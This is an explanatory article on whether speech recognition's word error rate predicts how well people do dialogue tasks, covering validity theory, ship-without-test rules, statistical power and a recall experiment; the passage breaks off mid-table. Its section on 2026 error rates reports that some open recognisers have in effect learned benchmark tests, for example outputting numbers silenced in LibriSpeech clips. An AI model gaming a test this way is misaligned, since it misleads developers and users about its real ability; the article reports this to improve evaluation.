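# Testing component metrics against human task performance: speech recognition in dialogue

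## Background: speech recognisers, dialogue systems and the word error rate

Engineers build most working AI systems from components that they can develop, replace and score separately. A voice assistant contains a speech recogniser, for example, and a search engine contains a ranking program. A team that improves one component usually reports a score for that component alone. But users care about the downstream task, which is the job that the component's output serves, such as setting an alarm, answering a caller or finding out what people decided in a meeting. Developers tend to assume that a better component score means a better result on the task.

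Researchers can test a component's metric against human performance by measuring how well people do a task with the component's output and finding out which parts of that output they use. Automatic speech recognition (ASR), software that turns speech into text, is a good case to study because researchers have been testing its standard score, the word error rate, in this way for over twenty years.

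### From speech to reply

The usual design for a spoken dialogue system is a chain of components, or cascade. Suppose a user tells a phone "set the alarm for fifteen minutes". The recogniser turns the sound into those six words. A language-understanding component turns the words into a request that a program can execute, with an action (set an alarm) and a value (fifteen minutes). The next component decides how to respond, which might mean setting the alarm and confirming it, or asking for the duration if it is missing. Speech synthesis then reads the reply aloud.

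In current systems, a large language model often does both middle jobs. According to *Discourse-Aware Dual-Track Streaming Response for Low-Latency Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026), most practical systems still chain a recogniser, a language model and a synthesiser, because developers can integrate and replace each module separately. Chaining them adds delay, since each stage waits for the one before it.

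Errors pass down the chain too. If the recogniser outputs "fifty" for "fifteen", the alarm will ring thirty-five minutes late even if every later component works perfectly. Some information is also lost at the first step. A transcript has no intonation, as *C3* (2025), a bilingual benchmark for spoken dialogue, points out, so the language model in a cascade can't use it to interpret a sentence that is ambiguous in writing.

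Speech-to-speech models avoid this loss by taking in and producing representations of sound directly. The survey *WavChat* (2024) distinguishes them from cascades by whether text is the central intermediary. A speech-to-speech model may never transcribe the user's words, so the word error rate applies only to cascades and other systems that produce a transcript.

### The word error rate and its relatives

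Scoring a recogniser requires a reference transcript, the correct text of what the speaker said. A program lines up the recogniser's output with the reference using the fewest possible edits, a procedure called Levenshtein alignment. Each edit is a substitution (a wrong word), a deletion (a missing word) or an insertion (an extra word). With S, D and I for the number of each, and N for the number of words in the reference transcript, the word error rate (WER) is

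WER = (S + D + I) / N

A perfect transcript has a WER of 0%. WER can exceed 100%, because inserted words count as errors but do not add to N. If a user says "yes" and the recogniser outputs "yes it is", the two insertions against one reference word give a WER of 200%.

The character error rate (CER) is calculated like the word error rate, but with characters in place of words. It is useful for languages written without spaces between words, and it penalises near misses less, since a word with one wrong letter counts as one wrong character rather than a whole wrong word.

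In the alarm request, the recogniser could output "an" for "the" or "fifty" for "fifteen". Only the second mistake would bother the user, but both get the same WER and the same CER. Each is one substitution in a reference of six words, so the WER is 1/6, or 16.7%. Each also happens to take three character edits, and the reference has 28 characters without its spaces, so the CER is 10.7%.

Weighted WER is an attempt to repair this. Each word gets a weight, and the formula adds up weights where plain WER counts words:

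weighted WER = (total weight of the errors) / (total weight of the words in the reference)

A simple scheme separates content words, which carry most of the meaning (nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs), from function words, which mainly serve a grammatical purpose (articles, particles, auxiliaries). Content words, including numbers, have a weight of 1, and function words have a weight of 0.25. "Set", "alarm", "fifteen" and "minutes" then together add 4 to the denominator, and "the" and "for" together add 0.5. A substitution adds the weight of the misrecognised reference word to the numerator.

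| Recogniser's output | WER | CER | Weighted WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| set an alarm for fifteen minutes | 16.7% | 10.7% | 0.25 / 4.5 = 5.6% |
| set the alarm for fifty minutes | 16.7% | 10.7% | 1 / 4.5 = 22.2% |

The second mistake now counts four times as much as the first. But the weights in this example are arbitrary, and other weights could make the gap any size. Nanjo, Misu and Kawahara defined a weighted WER in 2005 for spoken search, where some words matter much more than others for finding the right document. A dialogue system would need weights suited to dialogue, and it is not obvious where to get them.

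Semantic similarity does away with counting words. A neural network converts each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, after training that places texts with similar meanings close together. A common score is the cosine of the angle between the reference vector r and the output vector h:

similarity = (r · h) / (‖r‖ ‖h‖)

Here r · h is the dot product and the bars denote vector lengths. A score of 1 means that the two vectors point the same way. The attraction of this measure is that harmless rewording lowers the score only a little, but the same can be true of a serious error. *SITAR* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "depart at fifteen" turning into "depart at fifty", which leaves nearly all of the wording intact but gives the traveller the wrong time. Its own metric grades errors by consequence. The lowest grade is for a change of expression that leaves the situation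 as it was, and the highest is for a change in the final outcome, which would presumably include this error.

### Why the word error rate became the standard

WER is easy to compute. Once somebody has prepared reference transcripts, a short program can score any number of recognisers against them without human raters, and the same output and scoring rules always give the same figure. This makes it possible to run public rankings such as the Open ASR Leaderboard, hosted by the AI company Hugging Face. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 systems on 12 datasets, and outside developers can submit new systems along with the scripts to test them. Rerunning an experiment with human participants for every new model would be far more expensive.

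WER also suits transcription itself. In dictation, the transcript is the final product (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Word Error Rate*), and every error stays in the message until the user finds and corrects it. A wrong "the" needs fixing just as a wrong number does. Favre, Cheung and colleagues, who are among the sharper critics of WER, grant in *Automatic Human Utility Evaluation of ASR Systems* that there is probably no better measure when transcription is the whole purpose, but they object that it seldom is.

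Critics of WER have had little effect on practice so far. *Evaluation of Automatic Speech Recognition Using Generative Large Language Models* (2026) still describes it as the reference metric, while objecting that it counts an error that ruins comprehension the same as one that leaves the meaning intact. WER is also used in training. According to the *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen-Audio ASR Team used 1 − WER as the main reward in reinforcement learning for its latest recogniser. In this stage of training, the model produces several candidate transcripts and learns to favour those with higher rewards. The team evidently did not think WER was sufficient by itself, since it added separate rewards for keywords and a penalty for invented text.

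### Error rates in 2026

Word error rates are now very low for clear English read aloud. The Qwen-Audio system has a WER of 1.19% on the easier part of LibriSpeech, a widely used collection of audiobook recordings, and 2.24% on the harder part. The leaderboard also includes meetings, earnings calls and parliamentary speeches. In March 2026, its best average WER was 5.42% for clips of up to about thirty seconds and 7.32% for longer recordings.

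Human transcribers make errors too. For *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) sent two standard sets of telephone calls through a commercial transcription service without telling the transcribers that it was a test, so the results reflect ordinary professional work. The transcribers had a WER of 5.9% on calls between strangers about a set topic and 11.3% on calls between friends and relatives. Microsoft's recogniser had 5.8% and 11.0%. These figures are not directly comparable with those on the leaderboard, which uses different recordings.

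Error rates are much higher for other speakers and languages. On seven East and Southeast Asian languages in a harder benchmark, Qwen-Audio averages 22.5% (WER for some languages, CER for others), the best result among the systems its developers tested on all seven. DrivenData's *Speech Recognition for Early Learning* presents an open model for children's speech with a WER of 5% at age twelve and over but 31% at ages three and four. For recordings about adolescent health in three Ghanaian languages (Dagbani, Ewe and Twi), *Benchmarking and Domain Adaptation of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) for Adolescent Health* (2026) reports WERs of 56% to 64% for models specialised in each language. One general-purpose model, Gemma 3n, exceeded 100% in all three.

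These numbers depend on the scoring rules more than a newcomer may expect. Before it computes WER, the leaderboard's program strips punctuation and capitals, removes fillers such as "um" and converts "zero" to "0". Mansoor and colleagues leave numbers as they are, because a person dictating a message would have to correct them. By default, they score against the script their speaker read from, because they take it to be what the user wanted to send. The speaker read 106 English messages aloud and departed from the script in 85 of them, so a recogniser that wrote down exactly what the speaker said would be marked as making errors.

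Recording conditions matter at least as much. In the same tests, Zoom's recogniser and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe had nearly equal WERs on English read in a quiet room, 7.4% and 7.3%. On whispered English their WERs were 34.7% and 8.8%, a gap due mostly to Zoom's recogniser leaving out 28% of the words. These results all come from one speaker, but a further test with 107 speakers also found Zoom's system among those that lost many whispered words.

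Another reason to treat the lowest figures with caution is that some models have in effect learned the tests. Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird found this in several of the eleven open models they examined in *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*. In one parliamentary recording, the speaker audibly begins with "Thank you", but the reference transcript omits it, and so did six of the eleven models. When the researchers silenced the numbers in LibriSpeech clips, some of the highest-scoring models still output the missing number in roughly 30% to 40% of cases. The leaderboard already had private recordings to guard against this, as Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) describes, but its default average leaves them out. It now also has a "Benchmark fitting" tab with two of the researchers' analyses for all models. Still, the progress is real,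 since most of the systems had word error rates below 10% on the new recordings that Mansoor and colleagues made in a quiet room.

### Two ways to test the score against people

Even without these problems, the figures would show only how many words a recogniser gets wrong, not which ones, and the alarm example is plausible. Voice Code Bench is a set of 300 workplace recordings containing 1,482 values that a program would need exactly, such as phone numbers and file paths. FLybot1050, Zhong and Bezzam (2026) report in *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* that two well-known recognisers both had a WER near 10% on it. One preserved 87.31% of the values and the other 78.81%, as graded by an LLM judge, a large language model used in place of a human rater. No one used these transcripts to carry out a task, so the gap is a reason to doubt WER as a guide to task performance, but it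 does not measure harm to users.

Researchers can find this out with two kinds of study. One is an outcome test, which measures whether people's success at the task varies with the metric. For the alarm, one could give people transcripts with different error rates, have them set the alarms, and count how many ring at the right time. Favre and colleagues ran an outcome test using meetings. Participants played a newly hired manager who had to find out what design teams had decided, using summaries drawn from either a correct transcript or one of four automatic ones. If WER is a good guide to this task, participants should do worse as it rises, and they should do about equally well with two of the automatic transcripts, which came from very different recognisers with almost the same WER.

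An information-use test is meant to find which parts of the input or output people rely on when they do the task. If someone who hears the alarm request is sure about "fifteen" but cannot say whether another word was "the" or "an", that shows the task required "fifteen". In *What Do Humans Hear When Interacting?* (Mori, Kawano and colleagues, 2025), people listened once to a short remark recorded in a noisy shopping mall, wrote a reply, and were then asked, without warning, to transcribe the remark. People can reply well without hearing every word exactly, so which words they reproduce is a clue to what a dialogue system's recogniser has to get right.

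A developer may well need both kinds of study. An outcome test can show that WER is a poor guide to performance on a task without showing which errors caused the problem. An information-use test can suggest better weights for the words, but people may remember a word that made no difference to their reply, or use a word and forget it a minute later. A metric with weights from such a test would therefore need its own outcome test before anyone relied on it to choose a recogniser.

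## Theory: what would show that a component's score predicts the outcome

An outcome test produces error rates and task success rates, and someone then has to decide whether the error rates predict task success well enough to rely on. Psychologists faced the same question with tests of intelligence, skill and personality, and most of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from them.

### Kinds of validity

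Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, mention an employer who tests how well workers manipulate blocks. The employer is interested in the score only because it may predict something else, such as how well a person will do the job. To check whether it does, a researcher gives the test, measures job performance later and computes the correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that shows how closely the two rise and fall together. Job performance is the criterion, and the test has predictive validity to the degree that it predicts the criterion. When both are measured at about the same time, psychologists call this concurrent validity.

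Content validity depends on sampling. A spelling test has it if its words are a fair sample of the words pupils should be able to spell. Construct validity applies when no single measurement can serve as the criterion. Nobody can observe anxiety directly, so a researcher with a new anxiety test has to collect several kinds of evidence, such as sweating palms after bad news and other people's ratings of tenseness, and check whether they are consistent.

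Much like an anxiety test, a benchmark for "reasoning" needs evidence that it measures the trait it is named after. Word error rate (WER) hardly needs validating as a count of wrong words, because anyone who accepts the reference transcript and the scoring rules has already accepted the result. But a team that takes a fall in WER from 12% to 8% to mean that more callers will get what they called for is predicting an outcome outside the transcript, and only evidence of predictive validity can support that prediction.

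In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1995) argues that validity belongs to the interpretation and use of a score, not to the test itself. WER may therefore be valid for choosing dictation software but invalid for choosing the recogniser in a voice assistant, even on the same recordings. Messick describes two faults a score can have. It can leave out something that matters (construct underrepresentation), or it can vary for reasons unrelated to what it is supposed to measure (construct-irrelevant variance). Scores on a history exam written in difficult prose vary for irrelevant reasons, because weak readers lose marks for history they know. But if the exam is used to select people for a job that involves reading as well as history, reading ability belongs in the score. For the alarm request, WER has both faults, because it counts the harmless "an" as an error and gives "fifty"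 no extra weight.

Ecological validity, the degree to which a test resembles real use, is a looser idea. In *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) criticise psychologists for using the term to dismiss experiments without saying which part of the real world they mean. Egon Brunswik, the psychologist who coined the term, used it more narrowly for the correlation between a cue that reaches the senses and the object it comes from. Most researchers now want something closer to Brunswik's idea of representative design, in which the researcher samples tasks and situations from the intended setting as well as people. For a recogniser, that means specifying the callers, phones, background noise and errands before choosing any recordings.

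However, a test that resembles the real task does not necessarily predict performance on it. A very lifelike test with a dozen callers may predict nothing. Manipulating blocks looks little like most jobs, but a test of it may still predict job performance.

### How seldom AI benchmarks get this kind of check

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for large language models, selected from 46,114 papers at leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. Twenty-nine specialists recorded how each benchmark defined, sampled and scored what it was meant to measure. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and even an argument that the tasks came from real work could count. A comparison with a more realistic setting, which comes closest to an outcome test, appeared in 31.2% of the papers.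 Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so in the rest a reader cannot tell whether one model's lead over another is due to chance.

The review excluded benchmarks that need audio, so none of these figures describes speech recognition. They do suggest that WER is not unusually neglected. If anything, speech researchers have tested it against data from people more often than most other researchers have tested their own standard metrics.

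In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to test whether benchmarks for the same concept rank the models in the same order (convergent validity) and whether benchmarks for different concepts rank them differently (discriminant validity). Safety benchmarks for the same concept often correlated weakly. Knowledge benchmarks correlated with reasoning benchmarks about as strongly as benchmarks within each group did, so the two groups may not measure separate abilities.

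BBQ, a widely reported test of social bias, tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than other bias benchmarks when scored by accuracy. In a typical item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might a model that simply reasons badly, and the accuracy score does not distinguish between them.

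Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests, whether two benchmarks both used an LLM judge predicted their similarity better than whether they measured the same concept. Similarly, WER and CER could agree only because both count edits against the same reference transcript, so their agreement may be a weak defense of WER.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, examined twelve benchmarks on one public leaderboard, including four that stand in for paid professional work or multi-step tool use. In a structural test, Zhu found no separate factor, meaning no pattern of variation that these four shared beyond general ability. In a predictive test, several factors together predicted the four held-out scores slightly better than a single general index did, but the index alone accounted for 77% of their variance, and the advantage reversed with another family of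 statistical models. Zhu concludes that anyone who calls a benchmark valid should say which test it passed. Both tests used only benchmark scores, so whether any of these scores predicts how well a model does real professional work remains open, as Zhu acknowledges.

Grading adds its own losses. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) surveyed 55 papers on the evaluation of AI agents and found that 26 had no measure of agreement between graders that corrects for chance. Caban also argues that losses multiply from stage to stage. If the choice of tasks keeps 70% of the valid signal, the simulated users 80% and the grading 75%, then 42% remains (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75). The percentages are illustrative, and Caban offers the formula, which assumes independent losses, as a rule of thumb. Still, it gives a reason to measure the final outcome directly instead of relying on separate checks of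 each stage.

### The case for people as the yardstick

If the final outcome is what counts, the argument for testing with people, and not just the finished product, depends on what their successes and failures can teach us about the information a task requires.

Suppose people receive transcripts without any articles and still set every alarm correctly. The remaining words were evidently enough, at least for readers who know what alarms are for. A metric that counts each missing "the" as a full error is then too strict for this task. Messick would call this construct-irrelevant difficulty, like that of a history exam written in difficult prose. Now suppose the transcripts keep the articles but get some numbers wrong, and people set the wrong alarms. A metric that gives numbers no special weight leaves out part of what the task requires, which is construct underrepresentation. Messick wrote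 about tests that people take, but the distinction also applies to scoring machines.

People's success at a task is stronger evidence than their failure. If they succeed without a piece of information, the task is possible without it. Failure shows only that these people could not manage in these conditions, since a program with access to the user's calendar might still work out that "fifty" should have been "fifteen". People's failures are therefore good but not conclusive evidence for counting an error.

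People repair errors that some language-understanding components cannot. Someone who reads "set the alarm for fifteen minuets" will hardly notice the slip, but a component that looks for the exact word "minutes" will find no duration. A recogniser could therefore do well with human readers and still break the product, which is a common objection to testing with them. The human result still helps locate the fault, because it shows that the transcript contained the information and the component after the recogniser failed to use it. That component may be the better one to fix, and large language models now do much of this repair work. But a developer who has to release a product next week with an older component that nobody will replace should test with that component.

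People may also rely on poor cues. Cronbach and Meehl warn that a criterion is sometimes no more valid than the test it is meant to check. They imagine a psychiatrist who rates an easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. Readers could similarly trust a wrong transcript because it has tidy punctuation. If they all make the same mistake, asking more of them would not help, because their agreement would not show that they are right. Caban makes a similar point about simulated users.

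An outcome test largely avoids this problem if it measures results rather than opinions. For example, a tester can check whether an alarm rang at the right time, whatever cues the person used. An information-use test is more vulnerable to it because it records which cues people rely on, good or bad. In Brunswik's original idea, how well a cue predicts the thing it stands for and whether people use it are separate measurements.

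Human task performance may also be only a temporary standard for speech metrics. People first judged temperature by touch, and they accepted the mercury thermometer because its readings agreed with what they felt. It then proved better than touch, because different observers got the same reading and the measured melting point of a material hardly varied from sample to sample. Cronbach and Meehl describe a similar history for Alfred Binet's intelligence scale, which survived because children's scores tended to match their teachers' judgments. By the 1950s, when a child scored high but three teachers complained, psychologists trusted the score. Researchers could likewise come to trust a speech metric over human task performance, but only after the two had agreed in many settings.

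The third objection is that a program, not a person, may use the output. Nobody reads the transcript inside a voice assistant, so an experiment with human readers might measure the wrong thing. This is a good reason to give the transcript to the program, as in tests with programs as users, but not to leave people out of the experiment. The caller still wants an alarm or a train ticket, and the researcher can measure whether the caller gets it.

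On balance, human readers are a suitable test of a recogniser when people will read its output, as with meeting transcripts, or when a developer wants to know which information any future system would need. They are a poor test for choosing a recogniser whose output will go to a fixed program.

### Four levels of evidence

Finding that a metric agrees with people can show different things, depending on what the researcher compared. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) distinguishes four levels of such evidence. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, writes about products built on language models, where teams score each change offline and would like to release it without an A/B test, a randomised comparison on live users. The examples in this table apply the four levels to speech recognition.

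| Level | What the researcher compares | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Single outputs | Readers give better ratings to transcripts with a lower WER |
| Cross-system | Whole systems | Recognisers with a lower WER also rank higher with users |
| Unit | Individual users in one trial | A new recogniser helps callers only by lowering the WER of their own calls |
| Trial | Changes to a system | Over many updates, larger cuts in WER go with larger gains in task success |

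A team that wants to release an update based on its WER needs trial-level evidence, because it is deciding whether to make a change. Teams usually have only evidence from single outputs or from rankings of systems. Offline tests of language models usually can't provide unit-level evidence, because they score individual outputs, while live results are measured per user. Speech teams can get unit-level evidence by transcribing a sample of real calls by hand, so that they have both the WER and the result for each caller.

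A score that predicts the outcome at one level need not predict it at the next. Schultzberg proves this for individual users and changes with a constructed example. In every trial, a random half of the users get a changed system. The change raises their score by δ points, and each point moves the outcome by b. The change affects the outcome only through the score, so the unit-level condition holds perfectly. Across trials, δ is 1 or 2 and the effect on the outcome, b × δ, is +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally likely.

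| Effect on score (δ) | Outcome per point (b) | Effect on outcome (b × δ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −1 |

If half of the changes that raise the score by one point make the outcome worse, and so do half of those that raise it by two, the size of the gain doesn't help decide whether to release a change. This example is artificial, since a better score rarely makes the outcome worse half the time. But a milder version could occur in speech recognition. If one update corrects articles such as "the" and another corrects numbers, the same cut in WER could bring almost no benefit in the first case and a large one in the second.

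A score can also predict the average effect of every change perfectly and still fail the unit-level condition. Suppose every change moves the average score and the average outcome by the same amount, but each user's score also contains random noise. Because of that noise, the score does not fully account for the user's result.

Rankings of whole systems are misleading for another reason. Take two groups of changes, and suppose that within each group the effects on the score and on the outcome are unrelated, each with a variance of 1. In one group both effects average −3, and in the other both average +3. Pooling the groups adds 3² = 9 to each variance and creates a covariance of 9, so the squared correlation is

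9² / (10 × 10) = 0.81

A researcher who looked only at the pooled data would see a strong relationship that exists in neither group. Comparing very different recognisers can produce a misleading correlation in the same way. If a study includes some recognisers with a WER of 40% and some with 5%, people will almost certainly do better with the 5% recognisers, and the correlation will be high even if WER is useless for choosing between 5% and 6%. Schultzberg regards validating benchmarks across very unequal models as the extreme case of this mistake.

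Agreement on single outputs is no safer. Imagine an LLM judge that accepts 90% of good answers and rejects 95% of bad ones, which most teams would consider accurate. An update raises the true share of good answers from 63% to 65%, but it also changes their style, and the judge accepts only 87% of good answers in the new style. The shares of answers that pass are

before: 0.63 × 0.90 + 0.37 × 0.05 = 58.55%
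after: 0.65 × 0.87 + 0.35 × 0.05 = 58.30%

A real improvement of two points now appears as a loss of a quarter of a point. Testing on more answers would only make the wrong result more precise. WER can also mislead in the opposite direction. When a recogniser learns the habits of the people who wrote the reference transcripts, as several open models have, its score improves even though it recognises speech no better.

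### How noise hides a relationship

A good metric can look poor when the measurements are noisy. Suppose a researcher has estimated how each of many changes to a system affected the score and the outcome. Both estimates contain random error because the test set and the number of users are limited.

Write Var(S) and Var(Y) for the variances of the true effects on score and outcome, and Cov for their covariance. The true squared correlation, which is the share of the variance in one that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for, is

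R² = Cov² / (Var(S) × Var(Y))

If the errors are independent of each other and of the true effects, they leave the covariance unchanged. But they do add their own variances, E(S) and E(Y), to the denominator:

observed R² = Cov² / ((Var(S) + E(S)) × (Var(Y) + E(Y)))

Dividing the observed value by the true value leaves two ratios, called reliabilities. Each is the share of the observed variance that is real.

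observed R² = reliability of S × reliability of Y × true R²

In Schultzberg's main example, a customer-support system, the true effects on the score have a variance of 4 and the errors a variance of 1, so the reliability is 4 / 5 = 0.8. For the outcome both variances are 0.09, so the reliability is 0.5. With a true squared correlation of 0.6, the researcher will observe about

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

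Someone who did not know about the noise would conclude that the score accounts for a quarter of the variation in outcomes, when it really accounts for 60%. Experiments with people are especially prone to this error because success rates based on a few dozen participants are rough estimates.

The remedy is to estimate the error variances from the data and subtract them before computing the correlation. In simulations with 200 changes, a true squared correlation of 0.5 and as much noise as signal in both measurements, the uncorrected estimate was too low by 0.37 on average and the corrected one too high by 0.03. Individual corrected estimates were still off by about 0.17, and few speech studies have close to 200 recognisers or updates.

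The correction can overshoot badly if the errors in the two measurements are correlated. With a correlation of 0.3 between the errors, the corrected value averaged 0.86 when the true value was 0.60. A speech team runs this risk when it computes WER and task success from the same small batch of calls, because a few calls from a noisy street could worsen both. Measuring WER on separate recordings is safer. The correction can also overshoot when the log contains only updates that passed an earlier check. In one of Schultzberg's cases, it turns a true 0.6 into 1.

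### When to release a change without a test

Schultzberg uses the corrected relationship in a rule for deciding what to do with each new change. The team first chooses an acceptable risk, say 10%. It then estimates the probability that the change harms users or gives them no benefit, given the difference it made to the score.

- If that probability is at most 10%, the team ships the change.
- If the probability of a benefit is at most 10%, the team drops the change.
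- In all other cases, the team runs an A/B test.

To calculate these probabilities, Schultzberg assumes that the true effects follow a bell curve in both dimensions. In the customer-support example, a change that raises the score by x percentage points has an expected effect on the outcome of

0.05 + 0.093 × (x − 0.5) percentage points

with a standard deviation of 0.216 around it. For the risk to be no more than 10%, the expected effect must lie at least 1.28 standard deviations above zero, which is 0.277. Solving for x gives a threshold of 2.94 points for shipping. The same calculation on the other side gives −3.02 points for dropping. Under this rule, the team can ship 14% of its changes and drop 6% without a test. The other 80% still need one, even though the score is a good predictor by most standards.

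The rule's limit on risk depends on the assumption of a bell curve. In one simulation, a fifth of the changes came from a hidden group with a weaker link between score and outcome. Of the changes shipped under the rule, 26% brought no benefit or did harm, compared with the permitted 10%.

Relying on the rule can also undermine it over time, because a team that ships the most promising changes untested stops learning whether they help. Schultzberg simulated developers who at some point began raising the score without helping users. The share of bad releases rose to 31%, and monitoring the remaining A/B tests caught the problem in only 1.7% of runs. When the team also tested a random 40% of the changes it would otherwise have shipped untested, it caught the problem in 96% of runs. This matters for speech recognition because some teams now train recognisers with WER as a reward, which could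 weaken whatever link WER has with the outcome.

Schultzberg also tried the method on real data from Upworthy, a website that ran thousands of randomised tests of its headlines. After exclusions, 183 comparisons between two headlines for the same article remained. An LLM judge (GPT-4o mini) rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was the share of readers who clicked. Both measurements were fairly precise, with reliabilities of 0.93 and 0.74, but the squared correlation after correction was 0.023, a correlation of about 0.15. Under the rule, a headline could ship untested only if its score improved by 134 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale, so every headline needed a test.

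We can't conclude much about LLM judges in general from this result, because clarity and curiosity are different things, and a headline that gives everything away may well get fewer clicks. Schultzberg chose this mismatch to show that a score can be precise and still predict almost nothing. WER is also highly repeatable, but that is no evidence that it predicts anything about users.

### What a handful of recognisers can show

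Experiments with people rarely compare more than a few recognisers, which severely limits what a correlation can show. The usual test converts a correlation r from n systems into

t = r × √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

and compares it with a critical value. With five systems there are three degrees of freedom, and the critical value at the 5% level is 3.182. Solving for r gives

r = 3.182 / √(3.182² + 3) = 0.878

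With five recognisers, a correlation between WER and task success has to exceed about 0.88 in absolute value to be statistically significant. The threshold is 0.63 with ten recognisers and 0.44 with twenty.

Many real relationships will fail this test. In the customer-support example, the true correlation is 0.77, the square root of 0.6. Even with perfect measurements, a study of five systems would detect a correlation of that size only about one time in three. With the noise in the example, the correlation drops to 0.49, and the study would detect it roughly one time in seven. Failing to detect a correlation therefore does not show that there is none. If five recognisers yield a correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.68 to 0.96, which includes both strong negative and nearly perfect positive correlations.

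Adding participants makes the success rate for each recogniser more reliable, but the study still has only five points on its graph.

Comparing two recognisers with the same WER, as in the meeting experiment by Favre and colleagues, avoids this limit. If people clearly do better with one of them, that is enough to show, without a correlation, that WER does not capture everything that affects performance. The strength of the evidence then depends on the number of participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 80% and 70%, a researcher needs about 290 attempts with each recogniser, if the attempts are independent.

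Equal results would be harder to interpret. With 290 attempts per recogniser and a 75% success rate for both, the true difference could still be as large as seven percentage points in either direction. The researcher should decide in advance the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and conclude that WER is adequate for this pair only if the whole confidence interval lies within that limit in both directions.

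When a large enough study is not feasible, Messick allows researchers to rely more on other evidence, provided that it adds up to a convincing argument. An information-use test can contribute to that argument, for instance by showing that people rely on the words that one recogniser tends to miss.

### A design for a good test

These points suggest a fairly simple experiment. The researcher first describes the setting, such as customers phoning a railway about delays, and samples recordings and tasks from it. Several recognisers then transcribe the same recordings. Some should differ in WER, and at least two should have nearly equal WERs but make different kinds of errors. Several such pairs are better than one, because a single pair might differ for a reason peculiar to that pair.

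The experiment should also include a correct transcript, to show how well people can do at best. A small group should attempt the tasks with no transcript. If they succeed, the tasks do not depend on the recogniser and cannot be used to test whether its score predicts performance.

The researcher has to balance differences in participants' skill and in task difficulty. In a Latin square, each group of participants works with every transcript once, and each transcript appears once with every set of tasks. The error rates here are examples.

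| | Tasks 1 | Tasks 2 | Tasks 3 | Tasks 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Correct transcript | Recogniser A (WER 6%) | Recogniser B (WER 15%, mostly function words) | Recogniser C (WER 15%, mostly content words) |
| Group 2 | Recogniser A | Recogniser B | Recogniser C | Correct transcript |
| Group 3 | Recogniser B | Recogniser C | Correct transcript | Recogniser A |
| Group 4 | Recogniser C | Correct transcript | Recogniser A | Recogniser B |

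Participants do their tasks in random order so practice and fatigue do not favour one recogniser. Graders should not know which transcript a participant had. Comparing B with C tests whether WER leaves out something important, and comparing A with both tests whether a lower WER helps at all. A larger study would add recognisers, with one more row and column for each. The analysis should treat people and tasks as samples from larger populations, because a railway would have little use for a result that holds only for the four sets of tasks in the study.

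If people do worse with recogniser C, one way to find out why is to restore the numbers in some of C's transcripts and as many articles in others, then give both sets to new participants. Both repairs lower WER by the same amount. If only the restored numbers improve the results, that is direct evidence for giving numbers more weight, and it does not depend on what people remember or say they used.

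Any new weights should be tested against outcomes from recognisers that were not used to set them. Other researchers can help if they can see the result of every attempt. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing such records because total scores hide faulty items and irrelevant influences. In a speech experiment, the records would include each transcript, the task and whether the person succeeded, so that anyone with a new metric could check it against the same people's results without repeating the experiment.

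## A recall experiment: what people take in when they prepare a reply

Weighting errors by importance requires knowing which words are important. This is fairly easy for a system that books restaurant tables, since developers can list the details it needs and count the errors in those. Two older metrics, keyword error rate and concept error rate, depend on a clear task of this kind. Open conversation has no such list, because a remark can have many good replies. Mori and colleagues therefore tried to derive the weights by testing which words of a remark people could still write down after replying to it. They expected to find selective listening, which they define as a subconscious ability to focus on the important parts of a conversation and ignore irrelevant sounds.

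### One remark, one reply and a surprise

The researchers recruited 297 Japanese speakers through a crowdsourcing site in September 2023. The researchers took their material from a set of first-person photographs, each with a remark that suits the scene and four or five sample replies. The audio clips were readings of these remarks, recorded in noisy parts of a shopping mall. They lasted 2.08 seconds on average, and most were shorter than four seconds.

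Each participant looked at a photograph, heard one remark once and typed a reply. The instructions were to keep the conversation going and avoid bland answers such as "I see". On the next page, participants had to write down the remark from memory as accurately as possible, a task they had not been told about. Those who were unsure could enter anything related to the remark, even a single word or the topic, but they could not listen again. Each person supplied only one sample because the recall task would not be a surprise a second time.

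Procedural problems reduced the data to 274 samples in which the recording and the reply belonged together. The researchers then removed unusable answers, such as those from people who had rewritten their own reply, and tidied others, for example by changing "He said hello" to "Hello". This left 246 samples.

In one example, the remark was "Look at this big turnip". The participant replied "Wow, it's huge" and remembered the remark as "Look! Big turnips, right?" The participant had clearly understood, yet the WER in this English translation is 80%, because two of the remark's five words are missing, one is wrong and one word was added.

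### People beside two recognisers

For comparison, the researchers transcribed the same remarks with the small "base" and much larger large-v2 versions of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. They also ran each model with a text prompt derived from the photograph, to give it some of the context the participants had. The table shows average error rates as fractions (0.41 means 41%) and average semantic similarity to the correct transcript.

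| | People | Whisper base | Whisper large-v2 | Base with photo | Large-v2 with photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WER | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
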